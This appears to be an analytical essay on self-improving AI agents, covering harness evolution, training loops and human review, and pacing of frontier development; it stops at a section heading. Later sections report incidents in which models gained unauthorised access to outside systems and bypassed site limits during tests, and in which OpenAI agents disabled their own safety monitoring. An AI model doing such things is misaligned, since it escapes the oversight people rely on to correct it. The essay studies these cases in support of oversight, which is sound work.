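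A larger context window holds more text but may not help the agent find what matters in it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, irrelevant skills hurt performance even though no agent had more than five skills at once. Five skills are far too few to fill a window, so the loss must have come from distraction or bad choices rather than lack of space. Because the prompts stayed short, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of length. A clean test would first add only irrelevant text, keeping the tools and task the same, and then add tools while keeping the amount of text the same.

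Even a small loss of accuracy in choosing tools compounds over a long run, as other errors do. LATM achieved 95% accuracy with six tools. At that rate, an agent that couldn't correct a bad choice would make 20 right choices in a row only 36% of the time. Newer models choose better and can usually recover from a wrong choice, but they also choose from far larger libraries.

Long histories cause the same problem as large libraries. Weng (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that experiment logs, code changes and error records often grow far beyond the context length a model was trained for. A self-improving agent produces a lot of this text because it needs records of its failures to decide what to change.

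### Keeping the context small

The harness can leave most tools out of the prompt and load them on demand, as Voyager does with its skills. Loading five of the 200 tools takes 1,500 tokens, compared with 60,000 for all of them, but the agent then depends on search to find the tools it needs. If the search finds a needed tool 95% of the time and a job needs ten different tools, it finds all ten in 60% of jobs. Tools that other tools depend on are the easiest to miss. *LIBRA* reduced this problem on three benchmarks.

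*Summarising the history*, as Codex does with compaction, shortens the other large block of text. The agent can then continue, but it can't consult details that the summary leaves out. An exact error message or the reason for rejecting an earlier idea may seem unimportant when the summary is written but turn out to be essential two hours later. Repeated summaries lose more of these details. If each one keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, five in a row keep 59%.

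Weng describes ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which tries to avoid this loss. It keeps lessons as separate entries in a list instead of rewriting the whole text each time. One component does the task, another draws lessons from successes and failures, and a third adds or changes individual entries. Ordinary code merges the changes into the list, so the model never has to reproduce the rest of it. The list still needs regular pruning, and a wrong lesson can stay in it as easily as a right one.

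Some evidence suggests that shorter prompts improve performance. One of AIDE²'s improved agents used much shorter prompts than the original and did better on several benchmarks, but it also had new search strategies, so the result doesn't show how much the summaries helped.

*Notes in files* remove the need to choose what to discard. The harness saves full logs, code changes and past results to disk, and the agent searches them with ordinary commands. Meta-Harness, another system in Weng's review, stores the code, scores and complete records of every earlier harness this way. The agent that proposes the next version searches those files instead of receiving them all in one prompt. The files also remain available after an interruption. However, the agent won't look for a relevant note unless it has some indication that the note exists, and a note about code that has since changed may mislead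 it.

The ARC-AGI-3 games provide the best measurement of memory in the experiments covered so far. Letting an agent update its memory raised the two models' scores by about 16 and 5 points. Those gains came within single games, where the notes stayed relevant throughout, so they don't show how useful notes would remain over weeks of changes to an agent's own code.

A main agent can also hand part of the work to *sub-agents*, each with its own context. If ten sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens of old failures and return a 1,000-token report, the main agent reads 10,000 tokens instead of 500,000, and the sub-agents can work at the same time. The total reading doesn't fall, so this saves context and time more than money. But the main agent gets conclusions without the evidence behind them, and if two sub-agents describe the same fault in different words, it may treat them as two faults. Weng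 recommends saving sub-agents' output as files and logs so that the main agent can inspect it later, though this helps only if something prompts the main agent to check a report.

Each of these methods adds a decision about what the model will see, and the agent can get it wrong. Meta Context Engineering, also in Weng's review, has the system improve how it makes that decision. An outer loop evolves the rules for selecting and arranging context, and an inner loop uses those rules to build the context for a task. Better rules could help with every later edit, so context management is one of the more promising places to look for compounding.

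### What has eased in 2026

Errors on checkable work have become much less of a limit. METR's 50% horizon rose from about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about a working week. If an hour of human work takes an agent 100 steps, a one-hour half-life corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per step, and a 40-hour half-life to about 0.017%. Few harness edits would take a programmer a week, so most single edits should now be well within a strong model's reach. In the autumn, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

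Gains are smaller in everyday research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The ratios are rough because the chart-based estimates are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, not direct measurements by METR. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its staff assign than on METR's original ones.

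The difference is smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of nearly three hours, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of just under an hour. If Naam's 16-minute figure describes similar work, the agents fail short tasks far more often than their success on long ones would suggest. Such failures are more likely to come from misunderstood requests or missing background than from errors that accumulate over time.

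Errors of judgement have decreased the least. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR's November update included a task in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A self-improving agent has to make this kind of choice at the start of every round, when it decides which weakness to fix and how to measure success. If it chooses badly, it can carry out every later step correctly without improving.

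## What tools cannot add while the model stays fixed

When an agent picks the wrong weakness to fix, the mistake comes from its model's judgement, which a new harness doesn't change. This is the main reason to think that a fixed model sets a ceiling on how far an agent can improve. The proof described earlier shows that gains must shrink under any fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is, which depends on what tools can do for a model.

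### Delivering known answers or finding new ones

The claim has a strict and a loose version. On the strict version, a harness only helps a model deliver what it could already work out. For example, the model may know how to fix the date bug in the accounting program but edit an old copy of the file or run out of time, and a better harness prevents this. Once the agent no longer has such failures, further improvements to the harness add nothing. On the loose version, tools let an agent do things its model could not do alone, such as multiply long numbers exactly, check a million cases or simulate a machine. The ceiling is then much higher, at whatever the model can achieve with all the programs it can write and use.

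Agents' edits to their own code are the best evidence for the strict version of the claim. Most of these edits change how the agent handles retries, file editing and error messages, and they add no knowledge about the task.

The best case for the loose version comes from mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, applies the propose-test-keep algorithm to programs instead of agents. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), many of these programs are search methods. The evaluator runs each one for a fixed time and scores the best mathematical object it finds. These programs examine candidates far faster than a language model could write them out token by token, and they found constructions new to mathematics.

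A tool can also store knowledge that the model lacks. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b matched descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Its accuracy was initially 13.5%. The improver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rebuilt the harness around a conventional statistical classifier that learns from labelled cases which character sequences go with each charge. Accuracy rose to 50.0% with no change to the language model's weights.

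The strict version is therefore wrong as a general rule. But a model still had to devise each of these tools and get it to work, and a calculator doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to calculate. How often agents build tools that do more than prevent slips has to be measured by experiment.

### More plans, or better plans

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured the two effects separately. Their agent planned trips of several days, and a program scored each plan from 0 to 1. An agent that delivers no plan scores 0, so the average score is

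*S* = *r* × *q*

where *r* is the share of tasks with a delivered plan and *q* is the average quality of the delivered plans. A harness that only gets more plans delivered can raise *r* to 1 at most, which leaves the score at *q*, the quality of what the model writes.

The agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, while another model, Kimi K3, read its records and rewrote its harness over 13 rounds. The agent's plan delivery rate rose from 59% to 88%, and its score rose from 0.156 to 0.292. The average quality of delivered plans also rose, from 0.266 to 0.332, but mostly because the agent now delivered plans for tasks where it had previously delivered none. On tasks with a plan both before and after, quality rose by only 0.011, or 0.022 on held-out tasks, and both gains are within the noise.

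The larger Qwen3.5-9B doesn't fit the strict version as well. It already delivered 97% of its plans, yet the new harness raised their quality from 0.309 to 0.392. Fewer of its runs got stuck repeating the same call, which may have left more steps for planning. The loop didn't reduce the share of runs that produced a poor plan without a visible error in either model. That share stayed at 25% for the 9B model, but it rose from 10% to 28% for the 4B model because runs that used to break down now got far enough to produce a poor plan.

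Tian and colleagues don't claim that every loop would stop at this point. The reports given to Kimi K3, the improver, began with statistics about the harness's own checks and never summarised which requirements the poor plans had failed, so the loop had little chance of fixing those failures. A first attempt to give the improver more information about the failures, with a different task model, produced no clear gain.

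### Gains shrink where slips are rare

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, looked for the same pattern in bug fixing. They ran one improvement procedure on every combination of eight programming languages and three models, using 20 bugs per language to change the harness and 50 others to test it. Many of the gains came from preventing three kinds of slip. Agents sometimes submitted code that didn't compile, submitted without running the relevant test, or edited a test file, which clashed with the hidden tests and made an otherwise correct fix fail. The most common slip depended on the language. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the slips that the researchers' software detected in C++, but less than 10% in Go.

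The new harness added almost nothing where slips were rare. Python had the lowest rate of detected slips, 5.6%, and none of the models improved in Python. GPT-5-mini was the weakest of the three models in a standard harness, but it also made few slips, and it gained little in any language. It mostly failed to find the faulty code or to work out a correct fix, and no rule in the harness helped with that.

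Among the failures their software could detect, Yang and colleagues found no case in which the new harness enabled a repair beyond the fixed model's ability. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the software detects slips, which are the failures that best fit the strict version. The researchers also noticed the two exceptions only after seeing the results, and ran each combination once.

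In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), two strong models each rewrote the harness they ran on. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, while more than half of GLM-5.3's came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer. GLM-5.3's rewrite therefore did more than prevent crashes, but this doesn't prove a new ability, since a model can fail at a task it is able to solve. The mapping tools that agents wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games also probably did more than prevent careless mistakes.

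### Why stronger models can gain less

Changing the harness improves performance only if the improver finds a useful change and the task model can use it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the improver and the task model separately. The table shows success rates in the starting harness and the largest gain, in percentage points, from any of three improvers.

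| Task model | SWE-bench Verified, start | Gain | SkillsBench, start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 |

A different mid-strength model gained the most on each benchmark. The weakest model had the most room to improve but couldn't use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a stored skill in only 25% of its runs and followed the instructions in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 opened one in 96% of its runs and followed the instructions in 76% of those.

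The choice of improver hardly mattered. With the task models held constant, the best and worst of seven improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a larger gain than Claude Opus 4.6 (3.8 points compared with 2.3). But these improvers could edit only skills, prompts and memories, and many models can write sensible advice of that kind.

Improvers differ more when they can rewrite the whole harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as improvers for the same task model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With little more than a terminal, the task model scored 29.7 on 448 held-out tasks. The improvers raised its score by 6.2 points (Gemma-4-31B) to 16.6 points (GPT-5.6 Sol). A set of human-built harnesses scored 47.5. Most of the gain came from search tasks. After GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and clean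 up pages, the search score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On office work, no improver added more than 3.3 points.

These gains are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers chose tasks where a better harness helps. Each improver also had only one run. But the experiment supports the idea that stronger task models gain less. With GLM-5.2 as the improver, the weakest of three task models gained 15.3 points, the middle one 13.8 and the strongest 10.4.

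In a self-improving agent, the same model writes the harness and works within it, but a model can benefit from a good harness without being able to write one. In Xu's experiment, moving from the bare starting harness to Codex, which people built, raised the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two GPT models, by 8.3 points and that of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol by only 3.9. But when each model wrote its own harness, Sol improved by 5.0 points and Luna got 9.2 points worse. Luna's harness deleted old messages, including users' requests, to save space. Its runs then became longer. Luna attributed this to useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

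A model of middling strength can gain the most from designing its own harness. Suppose a weak model loses 30% of tasks to slips that a harness could prevent, but can work out how to prevent only a fifth of them. It gains 6 points. A middling model that loses 20% and can prevent three fifths gains 12. A strong model that loses only 5% gains 4.5, even though it can prevent nine tenths. The strong model might make many more preventable slips on harder tasks, so a small gain on one benchmark doesn't mean that it couldn't gain more on another.

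### Training on the improved agent's work

If further changes to the harness would add little, the remaining option is to change the model's weights. The improved agent attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the successful attempts become training data for the model. The trained model then goes back into the harness, and the cycle can repeat.

Tian and colleagues did this with the successful runs of their improved travel planners, using 82 runs for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs less compute than training the whole model. The table gives scores on held-out tasks.

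| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| New harness only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Training only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

For the 9B model, training cut the share of runs with a poor plan but no visible slip from 28% to 5%, which the new harness had failed to do. But the model scored about the same with training, the harness, or both, so their benefits largely overlapped. For the 4B model, the two changes gave gains of 0.133 and 0.126 separately and 0.215 together, less than the 0.259 sum of the separate gains. The changes therefore did not compound for either model.

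Training also can't replace everything in a harness. On a web-browsing benchmark, the largest single gain came from showing the model its last two pages instead of one. Training on the resulting runs didn't help, presumably because training can't give the model a page it never receives.

Hebbar and colleagues switched to training only after harness changes stopped helping. Their three tasks were the legal cases, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, and filling gaps in measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better in every row.

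| Task | Start | New harness | New harness and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Graphics program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The comparison behind the apparent large gains from training has problems. According to the paper, the training rewards for the legal task came from running solutions on the test cases, so the 70.1% result may not carry over to new cases. Training also involves many extra attempts, and the researchers don't report how the harness alone performs with as many. In the gene task, the improvement came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A fixed model could easily have written those lines, but the harness loop never produced them, which suggests that it stopped short of what a fixed model can achieve.

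*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoEvo-RSI, which alternates between changing the harness and training the model for ten rounds. A new harness may require tool calls in a format the model hasn't learned, or include tools the model uses badly. CoEvo-RSI therefore keeps every earlier harness and every trained version of the model, and searches for pairs that work well together. In one run, the final harness worked best with a model from round 3.

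The task model was Qwen3.5-9B. In one set of tests, it read the records of a failed team of agents and had to name the agent responsible. The table compares CoEvo-RSI with Self-Harness, which changes only the harness, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes only the weights.

| Benchmark | Before | Self-Harness | GRPO | CoEvo-RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 37.9% | 56.9% | 37.9% | 68.4% |
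| Who&When, automatically built teams | 50.0% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| Who&When Pro | 57.2% | 47.9% | 62.5% | 69.4% |
| TraceElephant | 25.6% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 70.8% |

On three of the four benchmarks, CoEvo-RSI gained more than Self-Harness and GRPO combined. This hints that harness changes and training can reinforce each other, but CoEvo-RSI also used different search and training methods, which may explain the extra gain. GRPO did better at identifying the exact step of the failure on Who&When Pro and TraceElephant. Su and colleagues describe the gains as specific to each field and don't expect them to carry over to unrelated work.

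In all three experiments, training raised the limit on how well the agents could do their tasks, but the models that proposed the harness changes (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) were not trained. For the gains to compound, the trained model would have to take over proposing the changes and do better at it than its untrained version in a swap test.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

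AlphaEvolve comes closer to a closed loop, because it runs on Google's Gemini models and has helped to train later ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in training. This made one important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit change for an upcoming version of the TPU, Google's AI chip. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling method recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

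The kernel result is an example of Amdahl's law. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, and even an instant kernel would save no more than that. The time saved makes the next Gemini better at inventing kernels only if Google uses the freed computing for more training or more runs of AlphaEvolve.

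A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use but did not update the 1% figure. AlphaEvolve was now regularly used to design the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This speedup is far larger than Gemini's, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily. But AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's model, so the gain doesn't feed back into AlphaEvolve.

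### The cost of each turn

Changing only the harness can be very cheap. In Evo-Bench, a full search could last up to 48 hours, and the improver's model calls cost from less than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro to more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the cost of running the tasks.

Training a small model adds hours to each round. Three rounds of CoEvo-RSI took 17.5 to 20.7 hours, or 6 to 7 hours each. Model calls for all three rounds cost $2 to $4, but training needed four H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting all four for 17.5 hours would cost $210. Much of the work in each round is producing training data. With 3,400 training tasks and up to three attempts at each, one round could require about 10,000 agent runs.

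Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than training an existing one on its successful runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. If the successful runs from one round add up to 70 million tokens, training a model with 9 billion weights on them takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 40 minutes on four H100s at 40% of their top speed. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take over 140,000 times as much computing. The same four chips would need more than ten years, and 4,000 chips would need about four days. The largest models need far more computing, so a company can repeat this slower loop only as often as it can afford a new training run.

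## Human review and approval

The cost of training limits how often a company can produce a new model, and so does the time people take to make decisions they don't delegate. In the experiments on self-rewriting agents, a program usually chose which edits to keep, but people had picked the tasks, written the scoring and restricted the agent's access to some files. A company that lets agents write its products and research software has more reason to involve people, because a bad change can affect its customers or its next model.

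### What people still decide

In the accounting example, an agent can find and fix the date bug alone. But people have to decide that wrong dates matter more this month than slow reports, and that a fix is acceptable if the invoice tests pass. They also decide that the agent may read the code but not the customers' records, review the fix before it is merged, and choose when to release the new version.

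In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how much of the remaining work it has handed over to Claude. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers still have to give Claude a goal, but they no longer have to tell it how to reach that goal. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions succeeded without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude was also judging the outcomes.

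Agents now also do much of the work of running experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But people set the goal and the measure of success before each test. The size of the speed-up also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

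A project from April 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of measure. It tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the practical problem remained unsolved.

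The evidence is more mixed on choosing the next step in an investigation. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and had several models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five were a detour, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would choose better than the researcher on about 29% of all decisions, so somebody would still have to recognise when its advice was worth taking.

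### When changes outrun the reviewers

Suppose a team makes 40 changes a week, each of which takes half an hour to review. The reviewers have 25 hours a week for this, enough for 50 changes. Agents then start producing changes ten times faster, at 400 a week. With the same reviewing hours, the team can still approve at most 50, so it finishes only 25% more work, as Amdahl's law would predict. The queue grows by 350 changes a week. After four weeks, 1,400 changes are waiting, and the reviewers would need 28 weeks to read them.

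Delays set in well before the reviewers run out of hours. If changes arrive at random and review times vary at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision:

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

Here *c* is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. With 40 arrivals and a capacity of 50, the average change takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 45 arrivals it takes a full day, and with 49 it takes a week. A team whose reviewers are already busy may therefore face long delays after a small rise in output.

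The reviewers could clear all 400 changes by spending less than four minutes on each, but they would miss more faults. They could instead use a quick test to pick the 50 most valuable changes and review only those. They would still approve 50 changes, but these might be worth far more than a random 50. How much agents speed up a team therefore depends on how well the team can rank the agents' work before anyone reads it.

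Anthropic reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" at the company. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but they may be a fair measure of reviewers' workload, since a person or a program has to check each line. If review time grows in proportion to the amount of code, an engineer who once spent an hour a day reviewing code would now need eight hours.

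All of that code was merged, so review didn't hold output at its old level. Engineers must have read faster, read less or left more of the checking to software. Figures for how long changes wait for review and how many faults get through would help show which of these happened, but Anthropic gives none. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Opinions differ on the quality of its code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now.

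Bottlenecks have also formed at other stages. Anthropic's staff have more ideas and new projects than they can pursue. In its first weeks, Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and patching them is now the slow step in defending that software. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, received about 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. The time people spend reading code is unlikely to have grown nearly as much.

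### What it costs to skip review

Removing the reviewers would end the queue but also let in the faults they catch. Suppose 10% of the agents' changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch 80% of those, and each sound change saves the team an hour of later work. Each week, 45 sound changes and one faulty one get through with review, compared with 360 sound and 40 faulty without it. The table shows the net hours saved per week, not counting the reviewers' own time.

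| Cost of finding and repairing one fault later | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43 | 280 |
| 5 hours | 40 | 160 |
| 10 hours | 35 | −40 |
| 20 hours | 25 | −440 |

The team gets more done with review when each fault takes more than about 8 hours, even though review blocks seven out of eight changes. When faults take less time than that, the team does better to merge everything and repair what breaks.

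A team may need human review for some changes but not others. A fault in a script that formats one report is easy to fix, but a fault in a shared tool or test spreads to later work, which somebody then has to recheck. Reviewing only the changes that other work depends on would greatly shorten the review queue and still stop the errors that take the most work to correct.

Review can also help people understand what they are running. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but faults are harder to fix when nobody knows the code. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, partly because it is hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. A careful reviewer would face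 the same difficulty.

### What automated reviewers catch and miss

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

Those bugs had all escaped the checks in place at the time, so the figure measures what automated review can add to the older process. If human reviewers catch 80% of bugs and the software catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 87%. But we can't infer how well the software would work alone, because the analysis left out the bugs that people had caught. The figure also doesn't include false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. For a fair comparison, researchers would plant known bugs in a set of changes, give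 the same set to people and the software, and record which bugs each missed.

If an automated reviewer caught only a third of the 40 faulty changes in the example and raised no false alarms, the break-even point would rise from about 8 hours to 12, so the team could safely skip human review more often. But the reviewer might make the same mistakes as the writer. A model that reviews its own code may misread a requirement the same way both times.

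Automated review also has to cover the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agent to do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found them a few weeks later, while gathering records to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, which a more careful reading of the first 141,000 would not have found.

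The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first pass flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, so human review was not a realistic alternative. But Claude would not have reviewed a case that showed none of the signs used in the first pass. Finding the four known incidents again is some reassurance, though four is a small number from which to estimate how many the scan could have missed.

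### Limits that companies choose to keep

An instant and perfect automated reviewer would clear the queue in the worked example, but the company would still have to decide which bugs matter and whether to give its agents access to customer records or the open internet. Some human steps are slow only because reading code is slow, and better tools could remove that delay. Others exist because a company wants a person to be able to say no. Better tools could make those decisions quicker and better informed, but people would keep making them unless the company chose to give up that control.

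Several incidents in 2026 led AI companies to add limits of the second kind. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced tighter containment and monitoring after its models had reached real systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' behaviour. Some tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Reviewing the agents' code would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the access the test environment gave them.

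In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, all with minimal effects outside the company. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Without that access, the evaluations can't show how an agent would behave on the real internet. Better containment might let the company restore access, so a limit people choose today may depend partly on the tools they have.

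OpenAI disclosed a different problem in the same month. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

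Either explanation is a reason to require human approval for changes to monitoring. If an agent turns off a monitor, nobody may see what it does next, so a mistake there is worse than an ordinary bug. Such changes should also be rare, so reviewing them should take little time. If 4 of the 400 weekly changes in the example touched the monitoring, reviewing them all would take two of the 25 hours. Most self-rewriting systems have a similar rule that prevents the agent from editing the outer program that tests it.

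### A waiting period between models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit on the larger loop, in which each model helps build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

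Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line across a broad range of activities. AI companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, and nobody considers that dangerous. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. Judging where each use falls in that range would be difficult, whereas the waiting period applies to all capability research with the new model.

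If each model has to wait *W* days before it can help build the next, a company can build at most 365/*W* successive models this way in a year, however fast the research becomes. That is about 6 models at 60 days and 4 at 90. The company could continue its research with older models during the wait. An agent could also keep using an older model to rewrite its own tools, so the proposal would barely affect the harness-level loop.

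Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. That would allow 26 links a year, but a frontier model takes months to develop, so for now the wait delays each round only slightly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives commercial pressure on AI companies as the reason for the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

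The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but finding and fixing so many suggests that part of the shortage of human oversight comes from how a company assigns its people.

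Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is far too short. If people lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits gain them only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström assumes that nothing advances during the waits, which favors the proposal. Häggström also argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay, and preferably stop, whether or not its rivals do.

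Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would miss out on its benefits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a different kind of limit, under which companies must prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. A company would then stop until it had the evidence, whereas a fixed wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, unless the agency extends it.

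David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. This is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't answer Sacks's objection about cost, and extending the rules to them would make the cost problem worse.

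Sacks's objection is stronger against assessments and audits than against the waiting period. An audit may cost a start-up almost as much as it costs a large company. The wait applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that makes small custom models would not be subject to it. It would most burden whoever had the strongest model, and might give competitors time to catch up. But much would depend on how the law defined "significantly greater", and a large company would be better placed than a start-up to influence that definition.

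The risk that rivals catch up also makes companies hesitate to slow down alone. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Better verification tools would therefore make it easier for companies to agree on a limit and keep to it.

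## Measured speed-ups in AI research, and forecasts

The case for a waiting period depends partly on how much AI already speeds up the making of new models. METR studied this for eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding covers model development as a whole, and tools that agents build could account for only part of the speed-up.

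### How METR measured the change

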